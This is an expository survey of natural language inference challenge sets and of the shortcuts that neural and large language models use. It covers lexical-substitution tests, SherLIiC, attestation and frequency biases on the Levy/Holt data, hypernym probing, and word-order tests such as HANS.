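Glockner and colleagues tested three neural models that had no access to a dictionary. Decomposable Attention matches each word in one sentence with similar words in the other and compares them. ESIM also matches words across the sentences, but first processes the words of each sentence in order, so that each word's representation reflects its context. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder converts each sentence into a single vector and compares the two vectors.

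They also tested two systems that use WordNet. KIM is a version of ESIM that takes the WordNet relation between each pair of matched words as extra input. The WordNet baseline looks up only the two words that differ. It outputs "entailment" if the new word is a synonym or hypernym of the old one, "neutral" if it is a hyponym, and "contradiction" if the two are antonyms or have a common ancestor at most two steps away.

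The table shows accuracy after training on SNLI alone and on SNLI and MultiNLI together. The accuracy of a program that always answers "contradiction" can be calculated from the label counts.

| System | SNLI test set | Glockner set | Glockner set, with MultiNLI in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% |
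| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | – |
| WordNet baseline | – | 85.8% | – |
| Always "contradiction" | 33.0% | 87.4% | – |
| People (estimate) | 87.7% | 94.1% | – |

The three models without WordNet scored 22 to 33 points lower on the new set than on SNLI, although people find the new set easier. KIM, which uses WordNet, scored 18 points higher than ESIM on the new set but less than one point higher on SNLI. This suggests that a model can do well on SNLI's test set without much of the knowledge that WordNet provides.

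The WordNet baseline confirms that a system can do well on this set without using the rest of the sentence. Its success also depends on how Glockner and colleagues chose the words, because the baseline treats any two kinds of the same thing as mutually exclusive, which is correct for colours and countries but not for types of musician.

Because 87% of the pairs are contradictions, the overall score mostly measures how often a model recognizes a contradiction. A program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system in the table. The imbalance also affects how the systems compare. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right and about 61% of the rest, while the WordNet baseline got 70.5% of the synonym pairs and about 88% of the rest. If synonyms made up half of the score, ESIM would be slightly ahead, with about 80% to the baseline's 79%. Glockner and colleagues advise against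 training on the set or using it as a main test of NLI, and suggest using it alongside the original SNLI test.

### Which word pairs the models got wrong

The averages hide large differences between categories of words. These are some of the fourteen categories, with accuracy after training on SNLI alone:

| Category | Example | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual-Stacked-Encoder | KIM | WordNet baseline |
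|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | red, blue | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Cardinal numbers | five, seven | 759 | 53.5% | 75.5% | 53.1% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Nationalities | Greek, Italian | 755 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% | 70.8% | 100% |
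| Ordinal numbers | fifth, 16th | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 92.1% | 70.5% |

The high scores on synonyms are weak evidence that the models recognize synonyms. Glockner and colleagues attribute the scores to word overlap, since the models tend to predict entailment when two sentences share all but one word, and entailment is the correct label when the differing words are synonyms.

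Synonyms also account for most of the set's entailments, and none of the fourteen categories is devoted to hypernyms. The set therefore tests exclusion thoroughly and synonymy to some extent, but it provides little evidence of whether a model can correctly label an entailment from "violinist" to "musician".

Glockner and colleagues explain the failures on contradictions in two ways. The first is that the contradicting words have similar vectors. All three models started with word vectors derived from the company that words keep in a large body of text. "Mexico" and "Peru" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are close together even though the countries are different. Decomposable Attention, which doesn't adjust these vectors during training, got 46.2% of pairs right when the cosine similarity of the two words was between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2% when it was above 0.9. (Cosine similarity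 is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.)

The second explanation is that the models had seen too few examples of the particular word pair. ESIM does adjust its vectors, and its accuracy depended on how many contradictions in the training data had the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis:

| Such contradictions in training | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
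|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

ESIM could therefore learn from a handful of examples that two words exclude each other, but those examples had to contain both words. Learning a vocabulary this way is inefficient because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of words.

### Antonyms in more varied sentences

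In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) applied the same design to MultiNLI's more varied sentences. This was one of several "stress tests", each aimed at a common source of errors. They took every sentence in the development data, used an algorithm to guess the sense of each noun and adjective, and replaced a word with an antonym from WordNet. In one pair, a joint venture "had justified itself by failure" in the premise and "by success" in the hypothesis. This produced 1,561 pairs in genres that appear in MultiNLI's training data and 1,734 in other genres, all labelled "contradiction".

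Replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always produce a contradiction. For example, "They can change the tone of people's voice yes" does not contradict the same sentence with "no" at the end. When three people checked 100 of the pairs, at least two accepted the label for 86. A model that judged every pair correctly might therefore score well below 100%.

The six models that Naik and colleagues tested scored between 6.3% and 36.4% on the familiar genres, where random guessing would score 33%. Most did worse than guessing because they tended to answer "entailment" whenever two sentences shared most of their words, which accounted for an average of 86.4% of their errors. On ordinary MultiNLI examples that contain antonyms, the simple baselines among these models averaged 67%, so those examples must contain other clues to the label.

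The antonym test also supports Glockner and colleagues' point about word pairs seen in training. Of the antonym pairs that two of the models both got right, 89.8% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of the pairs that both got wrong. Seeing a pair in training therefore helped but did not guarantee a correct answer.

### How pretrained models changed the scores

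BERT largely solved the Glockner set within about a year of the set's release. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT scored 94.3% when fine-tuned on SNLI alone, compared with 68.7% for ESIM and 49.9% for Decomposable Attention. Adding MultiNLI to the training data raised BERT's score to 95.8%, slightly above estimated human accuracy and higher than its 91.0% on SNLI's test set.

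BERT can't have scored 95.8% just by answering "contradiction". It made about 340 errors, so even if all of them were on entailments, it would still have labelled about 65% of the 982 entailments correctly. BERT's training on unlabelled text is the most likely source of the improvement, because BERT and ESIM learned from the same labelled pairs when both were trained on SNLI alone.

The antonym stress test was harder for such models. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) tested BERT and two similar pretrained models, RoBERTa and XLNet, all fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

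| Model | MultiNLI, familiar genres | Antonyms, familiar genres | Antonyms, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 64.6% | 59.2% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 63.9% | 59.2% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 74.7% | 70.9% |

These scores are roughly 50 points above Aspillaga and colleagues' older baselines, but far below BERT's score on the Glockner set. Doubtful labels can explain part of the difference, but if about 86% of the labels are right, BERT still fell some 20 points short of that. The MultiNLI sentences are also more varied than SNLI's captions, and the models had not trained on these premises, whereas the Glockner set takes its premises from SNLI's training data.

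*Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports accuracy in the high 80s for RoBERTa on the antonym test, about as high as the labels allow. Those models had more varied training data, including examples people wrote to fool earlier models, and the researchers tuned them on a development portion of the stress test. The correct label on the antonym test is always "contradiction", so tuning can raise a model's score just by making it give that answer more often.

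### Verbs in context

The Glockner set contains few verbs, and its most common label is contradiction. *SherLIiC* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2019) instead tests entailment between verb phrases. The two sentences in each pair have the same participants and differ only in the phrase that connects them. For example, "A is granting to B" entails "A is giving to B".

Whether one verb entails another can depend on the rest of the sentence. "Bezos runs Amazon" entails "Bezos leads Amazon", but "My mac runs macOS" does not entail "My mac leads macOS". A program that used only the verbs "run" and "lead" would give both pairs the same label. SherLIiC therefore specifies the type of each participant, such as person or location.

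Schmitt and Schütze found candidate pairs automatically in ClueWeb09, a large collection of web pages, with names linked to entries in the knowledge base Freebase. A parser extracted the phrases that connect two names, such as "is annexing", and a program recorded which pairs of names each phrase connects. The researchers then looked for phrases that connect many of the same pairs. For a premise phrase A and a hypothesis phrase B, they calculated

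Relv(A, B) = P(B | A) / P(B) = |A ∩ B| · N / (|A| · |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of name pairs that each phrase connects, |A ∩ B| is the number that both connect, and N is the number of possible name pairs. Suppose N is a million, A connects 20 pairs, B connects 50, and both connect 10 of the same pairs. Half of A's pairs also occur with B, compared with 0.005% of all pairs, so the ratio is 10,000. Schmitt and Schütze required a ratio of at least 1,000. They also required statistical significance and a variety of names, because a few famous names can make unrelated phrases look related.

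This produced about 960,000 candidates. Crowd workers judged a random sample, in which each premise was presented as a fact with three example names for each participant. For instance, they decided whether a location that is annexing another is certain to be taking control of it. After the researchers removed incomprehensible items, 3,985 pairs remained, of which 33% were entailments. At least five workers judged each pair, and they were unanimous on 53% of the pairs.

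Word-similarity methods do badly on SherLIiC because the mining step has already selected phrases that occur with the same names. The entailments and the non-entailments both consist of closely associated phrases, so the association no longer distinguishes them. The best similarity-based systems wrongly accepted these pairs, among others:

- "A is B's ruler" and "A is dictator of B". The entailment holds only in the other direction, and cosine similarity is the same in both.
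- "A is fighting with B" and "A is allied with B". The phrases are close to opposites, but both are common in writing about wars.
- "A is seeking from B" and "B is giving to A". The second is a possible outcome of the first, but not a certain one.
- "A is winning war against B" and "A is declaring war on B". The two events belong together but rarely happen at the same time, as the workers' instructions required.

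The table shows results on the SherLIiC test set, including later results. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a high F1 requires both to be high.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 33.3% | 100% | 49.9% |
| Six existing collections of inference rules, combined | 40.4% | 49.3% | 44.4% |
| ESIM trained on MultiNLI | 39.0% | 83.3% | 53.1% |
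| Similarity of general word vectors | 52.0% | 60.6% | 55.9% |
| Best similarity method in 2019 | 51.8% | 72.7% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary fine-tuning | 60.5% | 85.5% | 70.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, handwritten patterns | 66.0% | 80.8% | 72.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, learned patterns | 67.9% | 81.1% | 73.9% |

ESIM barely did better than always answering "entailment", which fits its tendency to give that answer when sentences are similar. The best 2019 system used the participants' types, but a version without them scored only half a point lower. Such methods therefore gained little from the context that SherLIiC provides.

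The RoBERTa results come from two later papers by Schmitt and Schütze, both published in 2021. In *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context*, they put each pair into a pattern such as "[hypothesis] because [premise]" and trained the model to classify whether the result made sense. They also used patterns that deny the entailment, such as "It is not sure that [hypothesis] just because [premise]". A pair counted as entailment if the best positive pattern scored sufficiently higher than the best negative one. In *Continuous Entailment Patterns for Lexical Inference in Context*, they replaced the words of the patterns with vectors learned in training, which need not correspond to any word.

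These models had only 797 SherLIiC pairs to train on, so the improvement over ESIM is probably due largely to pretraining. They still made mistakes about events whose outcome is open. For example, they took the statement that one team is playing against another to imply that the first is beating the second.

SherLIiC doesn't test direction systematically because it doesn't include both orders of each pair. "John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA", for example, but not vice versa. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) therefore used the Levy/Holt data, which include both orders. The next section covers these data.

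### Word meaning and world knowledge

One objection to these test sets is that they measure knowledge of the world as much as knowledge of words. A model that confuses Mars with Venus may lack a fact about astronomy. SherLIiC's entailments include that a country's president represents it, which depends on what presidents typically do. They also include that someone who interviews a person asks them something, which depends on how interviews normally go.

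Datasets that reward background knowledge can be defended as consistent with the definition of NLI, because the labels record what a typical reader would infer, and readers use what they know. Pavlick (2017), in *Compositional Lexical Semantics in Natural Language Inference*, gives the example of "My dad is the richest man in the world", which by this standard could entail "My dad is Bill Gates" when Gates was the richest.

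Background knowledge can override the usual relation between two phrases. People who read "The crowd roared" accept that "The enthusiastic crowd roared" follows, although not every crowd is enthusiastic. When Pavlick tested systems on pairs that differed by one modifier like "enthusiastic", none did significantly better than chance.

That answers the objection for NLI, but a researcher who wants to measure word meaning alone still has to separate it from world knowledge. The Glockner set makes this fairly easy because it reports each category separately. Decomposable Attention got only 41.6% of the antonyms and 53.5% of the cardinal numbers right. Recognizing that "loves" and "dislikes" are opposites or that five is not seven requires no geography or astronomy, so its failures can't all come from missing facts about the world. SherLIiC's main results combine all its pairs into one score,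 so an error there could come from missing knowledge of what a verb means or of how the events it describes usually unfold.

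## How large language models judge entailment between words

"Ann whispered to Ben" entails "Ann talked to Ben" because whispering is a way of talking. A large language model may label this pair correctly by using the relation between the two verbs. But it could also do so because "talk" is the more common verb, or because its training text mentioned that Ann and Ben had talked. To find out which of these a model relies on, researchers look for pairs where the verbs' meanings lead to one answer and word frequency or the training text leads to the other.

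### The Levy/Holt data

Most of these experiments use the Levy/Holt dataset. As in SherLIiC, the two sentences in each pair differ only in the phrase that connects two participants. *Annotating Relation Inference in Context via Question Answering* (Levy and Dagan, 2016) built the original version by turning entailment into question answering. Crowd workers saw questions such as "Which food is included in chocolate?" with automatically retrieved statements such as "chocolate is made from the cocoa bean", and marked the statements that answered the question. If this statement answers the question, it entails "the cocoa bean is included in chocolate".

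Levy and Dagan replaced the name in the answer with the word "country" so that workers had to judge the verb alone. Eritrea borders Ethiopia, so someone who read "Eritrea invaded Ethiopia" might accept it as an answer to "Which country borders Ethiopia?" But invading a country does not entail bordering it, since Italy also invaded Ethiopia and does not border it. Levy and Dagan kept an example if at least four of five workers agreed, which left 16,371 examples, of which 3,147 were entailments.

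A later version by Xavier Holt includes the reverse of every pair. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* sorts the result into four groups:

| Does the entailment hold? | Example | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only from premise to hypothesis | "shopped in", "went to" | 892 |
| Only from hypothesis to premise | "went to", "shopped in" | 892 |
| In both directions | "arrived at", "got to" | 1,939 |
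| In neither direction | "shopped in", "fell ill in" | 9,198 |

The 1,784 pairs in the top two rows form the directional subset. This subset is the hard part of the dataset because the similarity between two phrases is the same in both orders, so a model that relies on similarity will get one order wrong. Similarity is much more useful for telling paraphrases from unrelated phrases.

Many of the results below use the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC). A model gives each pair a confidence score, and lowering the score that counts as "entailment" raises recall but usually lowers precision. The AUC summarises performance over all these cut-offs. Because random guessing does better on some subsets than on others, *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* rescales it:

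AUC_norm = (AUC_ξ − ξ) / (1 − ξ)

Here ξ is the precision of random guessing, and AUC_ξ is the area under the part of the curve where precision is above ξ. In the directional subset ξ is 0.5, so an area of 0.75 becomes a score of 50%. Random guessing scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%.

RoBERTa fine-tuned on paraphrases and unrelated pairs scored 79.1% on other pairs of that kind but 0.2% on the directional subset. Fine-tuning on directional pairs raised the directional score to 82.9%, but a version given only the hypothesis still scored 48.9%. Since direction is a relation between two phrases and can't be judged from one, RoBERTa had evidently learned accidental patterns in the hypotheses.

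A prompted model does not train on these pairs, so it cannot learn such patterns from them. It can still bring shortcuts from its pretraining. (A newer dataset called ANT has 2,930 directional questions based on expert labels, and *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* (2022) describes it as an improvement on Levy/Holt. Most work on these shortcuts uses Levy/Holt.)

### Attestation bias

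The crowd workers might have answered from general knowledge if Levy and Dagan had not hidden the names. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that large language models make this mistake. They tend to predict entailment when they already judge the hypothesis to be true, regardless of the premise, a tendency the paper calls attestation bias.

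The researchers tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. First they asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the phrase relating the people or things in the premise with a random one that also suited them. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". If the premise becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", the hypothesis is still true but no longer follows from the premise.

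When premises were random, GPT-3.5 predicted entailment for 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it judged true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises entailed the hypothesis by accident, too few to explain GPT-3.5's 41.3%. LLaMA and PaLM were only pretrained, so the bias must come from pretraining.

McKenna and colleagues also divided the original directional pairs by whether belief in the hypothesis leads to the right label. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and the hypothesis is a well-known fact, so this pair is consistent with the bias. The reverse pair is adversarial, because "Google bought YouTube" is also a well-known fact but does not follow from "Google owns YouTube". These are the normalised AUC scores:

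| Model | Consistent pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5% | 8.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0% | 10.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1% | 31.5% |

An unclear definition of entailment is unlikely to explain these failures, because the prompt contained four worked examples, one of which explained that owning YouTube does not imply buying it. An instruction to ignore whether the statements were true helped only slightly, lowering GPT-3.5's figures from 41.3% to 39.0% and from 18.8% to 17.6%.

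GPT-4 showed the same weakness in a smaller test. Its F1 was 85.1% on consistent pairs and 67.6% on adversarial ones. Always answering "entailment" would have scored 70.3% and 62.0%, respectively.

### Hiding the names

If the names trigger the memory, removing them should help. McKenna and colleagues tried this with pairs such as "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice", replacing the names either with placeholders ("location X exports tons of food Y") or with other real names of the same type ("Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies"). Neither change affects the correct label.

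GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common names. Its precision stayed between 62% and 69%. The drop in recall shows that the original names helped it find the right answer. McKenna and colleagues suggest that common names do the most harm because training on a lot of text about something makes a model worse at drawing new conclusions about it. That fits attestation bias, since a model trained on a lot of text about Helsinki would be more likely to reject the claim that the city exports Granny Smith apples.

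Replacing names with placeholders narrowed the gap between consistent and adversarial pairs from 57 points to 18 for LLaMA and from 74 to 48 for GPT-3.5, partly because scores on the consistent pairs fell. The placeholders also worsened a different bias. When the models could no longer use what they remembered about the names, they relied more on how common the verbs were.

### Frequency bias

Frequency bias is the tendency to predict entailment when the hypothesis uses a more common word than the premise. McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's collection of digitised books and excluded the directional pairs whose phrases were about equally common, a third of the total. The rule "the more common phrase follows from the less common one" is right for 972 of the remaining 1,192 pairs and wrong for the other 220.

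A program that followed this rule, using only a word-frequency list, and guessed at random on the other pairs would get about 71% of the directional subset right. That is close to the accuracy of three large models of 2023. The precision and recall that McKenna and colleagues report imply an accuracy of about 67% for LLaMA, 68% for GPT-3.5 and 74% for PaLM.

The rule works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) compared verbs in WordNet and found that hypernyms such as "talk" were about three times as frequent as hyponyms such as "whisper" (12.18 against 4.13 on the paper's scale). The general verb applies to more situations, so people use it more often. But frequency is not part of a word's meaning, and the rule has many exceptions. For example, "The judge saw the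 violinist" entails "The judge perceived the violinist", although "see" is much more common than "perceive". The rule is still right often enough to raise a model's score, as is its structural counterpart, the lexical overlap heuristic (covered in the next section).

Cheng, Wang and Steedman measured the bias in each pair as a difference:

Bias(hypothesis, premise) = Freq(hypothesis) − Freq(premise)

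Freq is the average frequency of the verbs in a sentence, ignoring names. A positive difference predicts entailment and a negative one predicts non-entailment. The researchers divided the directional Levy/Holt pairs into consistent pairs, where this prediction matches the label, and adversarial pairs, where it does not.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman tested four models before and after fine-tuning on entailment graphs, which are networks of rules, such as "buying entails owning", that programs extract from large amounts of text. The table gives the AUC they report. It appears not to be normalised, in which case random guessing would score about 50%.

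| Model | Consistent | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 57.2% | 8.1 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 83.6% | 58.8% | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5% | 65.0% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B, fine-tuned | 80.8% | 62.2% | 18.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0% | 61.7% | 12.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | 85.2% | 62.5% | 22.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3% | 70.6% | 13.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, fine-tuned | 85.3% | 69.7% | 15.6 |

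All the models scored higher on the consistent pairs than on the adversarial pairs. But a model that used only frequency would score well below 50% on the adversarial pairs, and these models scored between 57% and 71%, so they must also use some information about what the verbs mean.

Fine-tuning raised LLaMA-3-8B's score by 11 points on consistent pairs and by less than one point on adversarial pairs. Cheng, Wang and Steedman conclude that the model had learned to rely more on frequency. This is likely, since verbs in the training entailments had an average frequency of 36 in the premise and 209 in the hypothesis. But the model may also have learned something real about verbs that offset this reliance, because relying more on frequency alone should have lowered its adversarial score.

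Fine-tuning on ordinary NLI data had no such benefit. After training on MultiNLI, LLaMA-3-8B's score fell slightly to 72.3% on consistent pairs and fell to 58.9% on adversarial pairs. After training on RTE data, its score stayed at 74.0% on consistent pairs and fell to 57.5% on adversarial pairs.

### What else could explain the gap

The consistent and adversarial pairs might differ in more than frequency. Levy/Holt contains both orders of every pair, and reversing a directional pair changes both the label and the sign of the frequency difference, so both orders land in the same subset. This keeps the labels balanced, but it also means that the two subsets contain different verbs. An adversarial pair needs a general verb that is rarer than the specific one, like "perceive", and such verbs may be more formal, more ambiguous or less familiar to the model. If people also did worse on these pairs,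 some of the gap would reflect difficulty instead of a shortcut. Cheng, Wang and Steedman give no human scores for the two subsets.

McKenna and colleagues' random premises provide a partial check, because they almost never entail the hypothesis. Names were also replaced with placeholders, so neither the premise's meaning nor a memory of the names could justify answering "entailment". LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were still 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to predict entailment when the hypothesis had the more common phrase. This is better evidence that frequency itself matters, but it is not conclusive, because a general hypothesis is also more likely to follow from a random premise by accident.

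It is also unclear how model size affects the bias. Three of the four models that Cheng, Wang and Steedman tested have only seven or eight billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest scores but also the largest gap before fine-tuning, so these results show no sign that the bias disappears with scale. The researchers acknowledge that one large model is too few to establish a trend.

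### Training on false conclusions

The entailment graphs in these experiments came from an earlier attempt to correct attestation bias. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model would stop relying on memory if memory didn't help it with its training examples. They took rules from entailment graphs and filled in names so that the hypothesis was false but still followed from the premise. For example, "Apple bought Samsung" entails "Apple owns Samsung", even though both are false. A model that checks the hypothesis against memorized facts will wrongly reject it, so the model has to use the verbs to answer correctly.

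To measure the effect, Cheng, Wang and Steedman built versions of NLI datasets in which attestation bias leads to the wrong answer. They report that the training substantially improved the models' inferences and reduced hallucinations (here, conclusions that the premise does not support).

But training on this kind of data also nearly doubled LLaMA-3-8B's frequency gap. Changing the names in a rule doesn't change its verbs, and most of the rules go from a rarer verb to a more common one. Training pairs balanced for both frequency and truth might avoid this side effect.

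*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) exploits attestation bias instead of trying to remove it. The method has the model rewrite the premise with other names, so that each new premise states something the model judges true. It then asks the model whether each new premise entails the matching hypothesis, and combines the answers. Suppose the question is whether "Google owns YouTube" entails "Google bought YouTube". One rewritten premise could be "Google owns Gmail". Google developed Gmail itself, so the model's memory now leads to the right answer, that owning something does not imply having bought it.

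Liu and colleagues report that this method improves models' overall performance on inference and reduces the effect of attestation bias. However, it tests what usually accompanies a fact, which can differ from what the fact entails.

### Whether models know which word is more general

Another way to avoid both biases is to hide the words and ask about the relation directly. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of dictionary definitions from WordNets in five languages. It left out any definition that contained the word it defined, so a model could not compare how common "bird" and "animal" are or rely on having often read the two words together. Definitions also avoid the ambiguity of words like "day", which can mean the opposite of "night" or the 24 hours that include the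 night.

The model classified the second meaning in each pair as more general than the first, more specific, a whole containing it, a part of it or its opposite. It then classified the pair again with the definitions in reverse order. An answer counted as correct only if it was right both times, so a model that labelled "animal" more general than "bird" also had to label "bird" more specific than "animal".

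Of the 3,069 pairs, 2,332 involved a hypernym. The table shows the F1 for these pairs, averaged over all combinations of languages. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no examples, and "five-shot" means it contained one example for each relation.

| System | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.60 | 0.66 |
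| Classifier using definition vectors | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Random guessing | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The best models can clearly recognize some hypernyms, but only five of the 17 models did significantly better than the classifier in the zero-shot setting. Both GPT-5.6 models did worse when the prompt included examples, which suggests that the scores depend partly on how well the prompt suits a model.

In the zero-shot setting, the 17 models answered correctly in both orders for an average of 22% of the hypernym pairs, and in only one order for 39%. In 68% of the cases where only one order was correct, the model gave the same label both times, in effect labelling animals as more general than birds and birds as more general than animals. RoBERTa had the same problem with Levy/Holt. It could detect that two phrases were related without identifying the direction of entailment.

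These results may understate what the models can do. They had to answer with a single digit, without reasoning first, and many of the 17 models are small. The classifier also had the advantage of training on relations between definitions. There is no human score for comparison, so it is unclear how far 0.72 is from a careful reader's score. However, WordNet's definitions are public, and a model that had seen them in training might score higher.

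Two studies of models' internal vectors also found that direction is harder to detect than relatedness. In one of them, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained small classifiers to identify relations from the vectors of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.1. They then reversed the word pairs, for example from "animal, dog" to "dog, animal", and changed the labels to match. On pairs originally labelled as hyponymy, accuracy fell by 24 to 29 percentage points, with the smallest drop for Llama 3.1. Accuracy fell much less on pairs originally labelled as hypernymy, so the vectors do not represent the two directions equally well.

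*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) scored how clearly vectors encode the direction of several relations. The highest score was only 0.18, for hypernymy in a LLaMA model, compared with 0.06 for fixed word vectors that ignore context. A low score does not prove that a model lacks the information, since it could store direction in a form the measure misses. But if direction is only weakly encoded, that would help explain why models rely instead on word frequency, which is an easy way to guess which of two related words is more general.

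## Test sets that keep the words and change the structure

To test structural entailment, researchers reverse the design of the Glockner set. They build the hypothesis by rearranging the words of the premise, adding or dropping only small grammatical words such as "was" and "by". For example, "The judge paid the violinist" does not entail "The violinist paid the judge". More lexical knowledge would not help a model classify this pair correctly, because both sentences contain the same words.

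Given the same premise, a system that ignores word order (a "bag-of-words" model) must assign the same label to two hypotheses that contain the same words in different orders. If the premise entails one but not the other, the system gets at most one right. Its accuracy on a test made up entirely of such pairs can't exceed 50%.

### Earlier tests of word order

In *Benchmarking for syntax-based sentential inference*, Bedaride and Gardent (2010) generated sentence pairs from a grammar. Their program took a formal representation of a meaning and produced the sentences the grammar allowed for it, such as an active sentence and its passive. They then paired the sentences and labelled each pair by checking whether one meaning logically entailed the other.

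The researchers chose 1,000 of the resulting 6,396 pairs, 500 of them entailments, so that word overlap would not predict the label. To check this, they calculated w, the share of the hypothesis's content words that also occur in the premise. They scored each entailment w and each non-entailment 1 − w. The average score was 0.49, whereas it would be 1 if overlap always predicted the right label.

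One of the systems Bedaride and Gardent tested, Nutcracker, looks for a logical proof of the hypothesis and falls back on word overlap if it doesn't find one in time. Among the pairs it could parse, it recognized 83% of the entailments but only 5% of the non-entailments. The fallback labels pairs such as "John gave flowers to Mary" and "Mary gave flowers to John" as entailments. When they changed every fallback answer to "non-entailment", Nutcracker's accuracy rose from 39.5% to about 60%.

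*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tests inference with comparatives. The premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails itself and contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman". Two other types of pair use "less" or "not" in the hypothesis, and each of the three types has 14,670 pairs. InferSent, a model that converts each sentence into a single vector, scored 50.4% on the pairs with identical words, 50.4% on those with "less" and 45.2% on those with "not". After training on SNLI, it mostly answered "entailment" when the two sentences had the same words and "contradiction" when one had "more" and the other "less", regardless of word order.

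These habits work well on SNLI. Dasgupta and colleagues ranked its pairs by word overlap and found that only 8.5% of the top 1,000 were contradictions, compared with a third of the whole corpus. But 40.7% of the top 1,000 were neutral, so high overlap in SNLI is better evidence against contradiction than for entailment.

*Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (Kim, Malon and Kadav, 2018) edited existing SNLI pairs. It rewrote the hypothesis "A woman is using a large umbrella" as a valid passive, "A large umbrella is being used by a woman", and as a reversal, "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Three models trained on SNLI labelled 81% to 84% of the passives correctly but only 1% to 5% of the reversals.

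A model could reject the hypothesis in the umbrella example as absurd without reading the premise. Kim and colleagues confirmed this by training a model on the hypotheses alone, including reversals, and it identified 96% of the reversals. They therefore swapped people's names in claims about Wikipedia articles, such as "Lois Lane" and "Lola Lane" in "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name." The hypothesis-only model got only 16% of these swapped claims right, so they were much more plausible. Models that had not trained on swaps got at most 4% right, though there were only 69 test pairs.

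### The three heuristics

*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, by McCoy and colleagues, introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set that covers many more constructions. They started from three faulty rules that a model might learn from MultiNLI and looked for sentences on which each rule fails.

| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
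| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up of its own words | "The judge was paid by the actor", so "The actor paid the judge" | "The actor was paid by the judge", so "The actor paid the judge" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", so "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran", so "The actor slept" | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

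A constituent is a phrase or clause that forms a unit in the sentence's parse tree. In "The doctor near the actor danced", the words "the actor danced" are adjacent but are not a constituent, because "the actor" is part of the phrase "near the actor".

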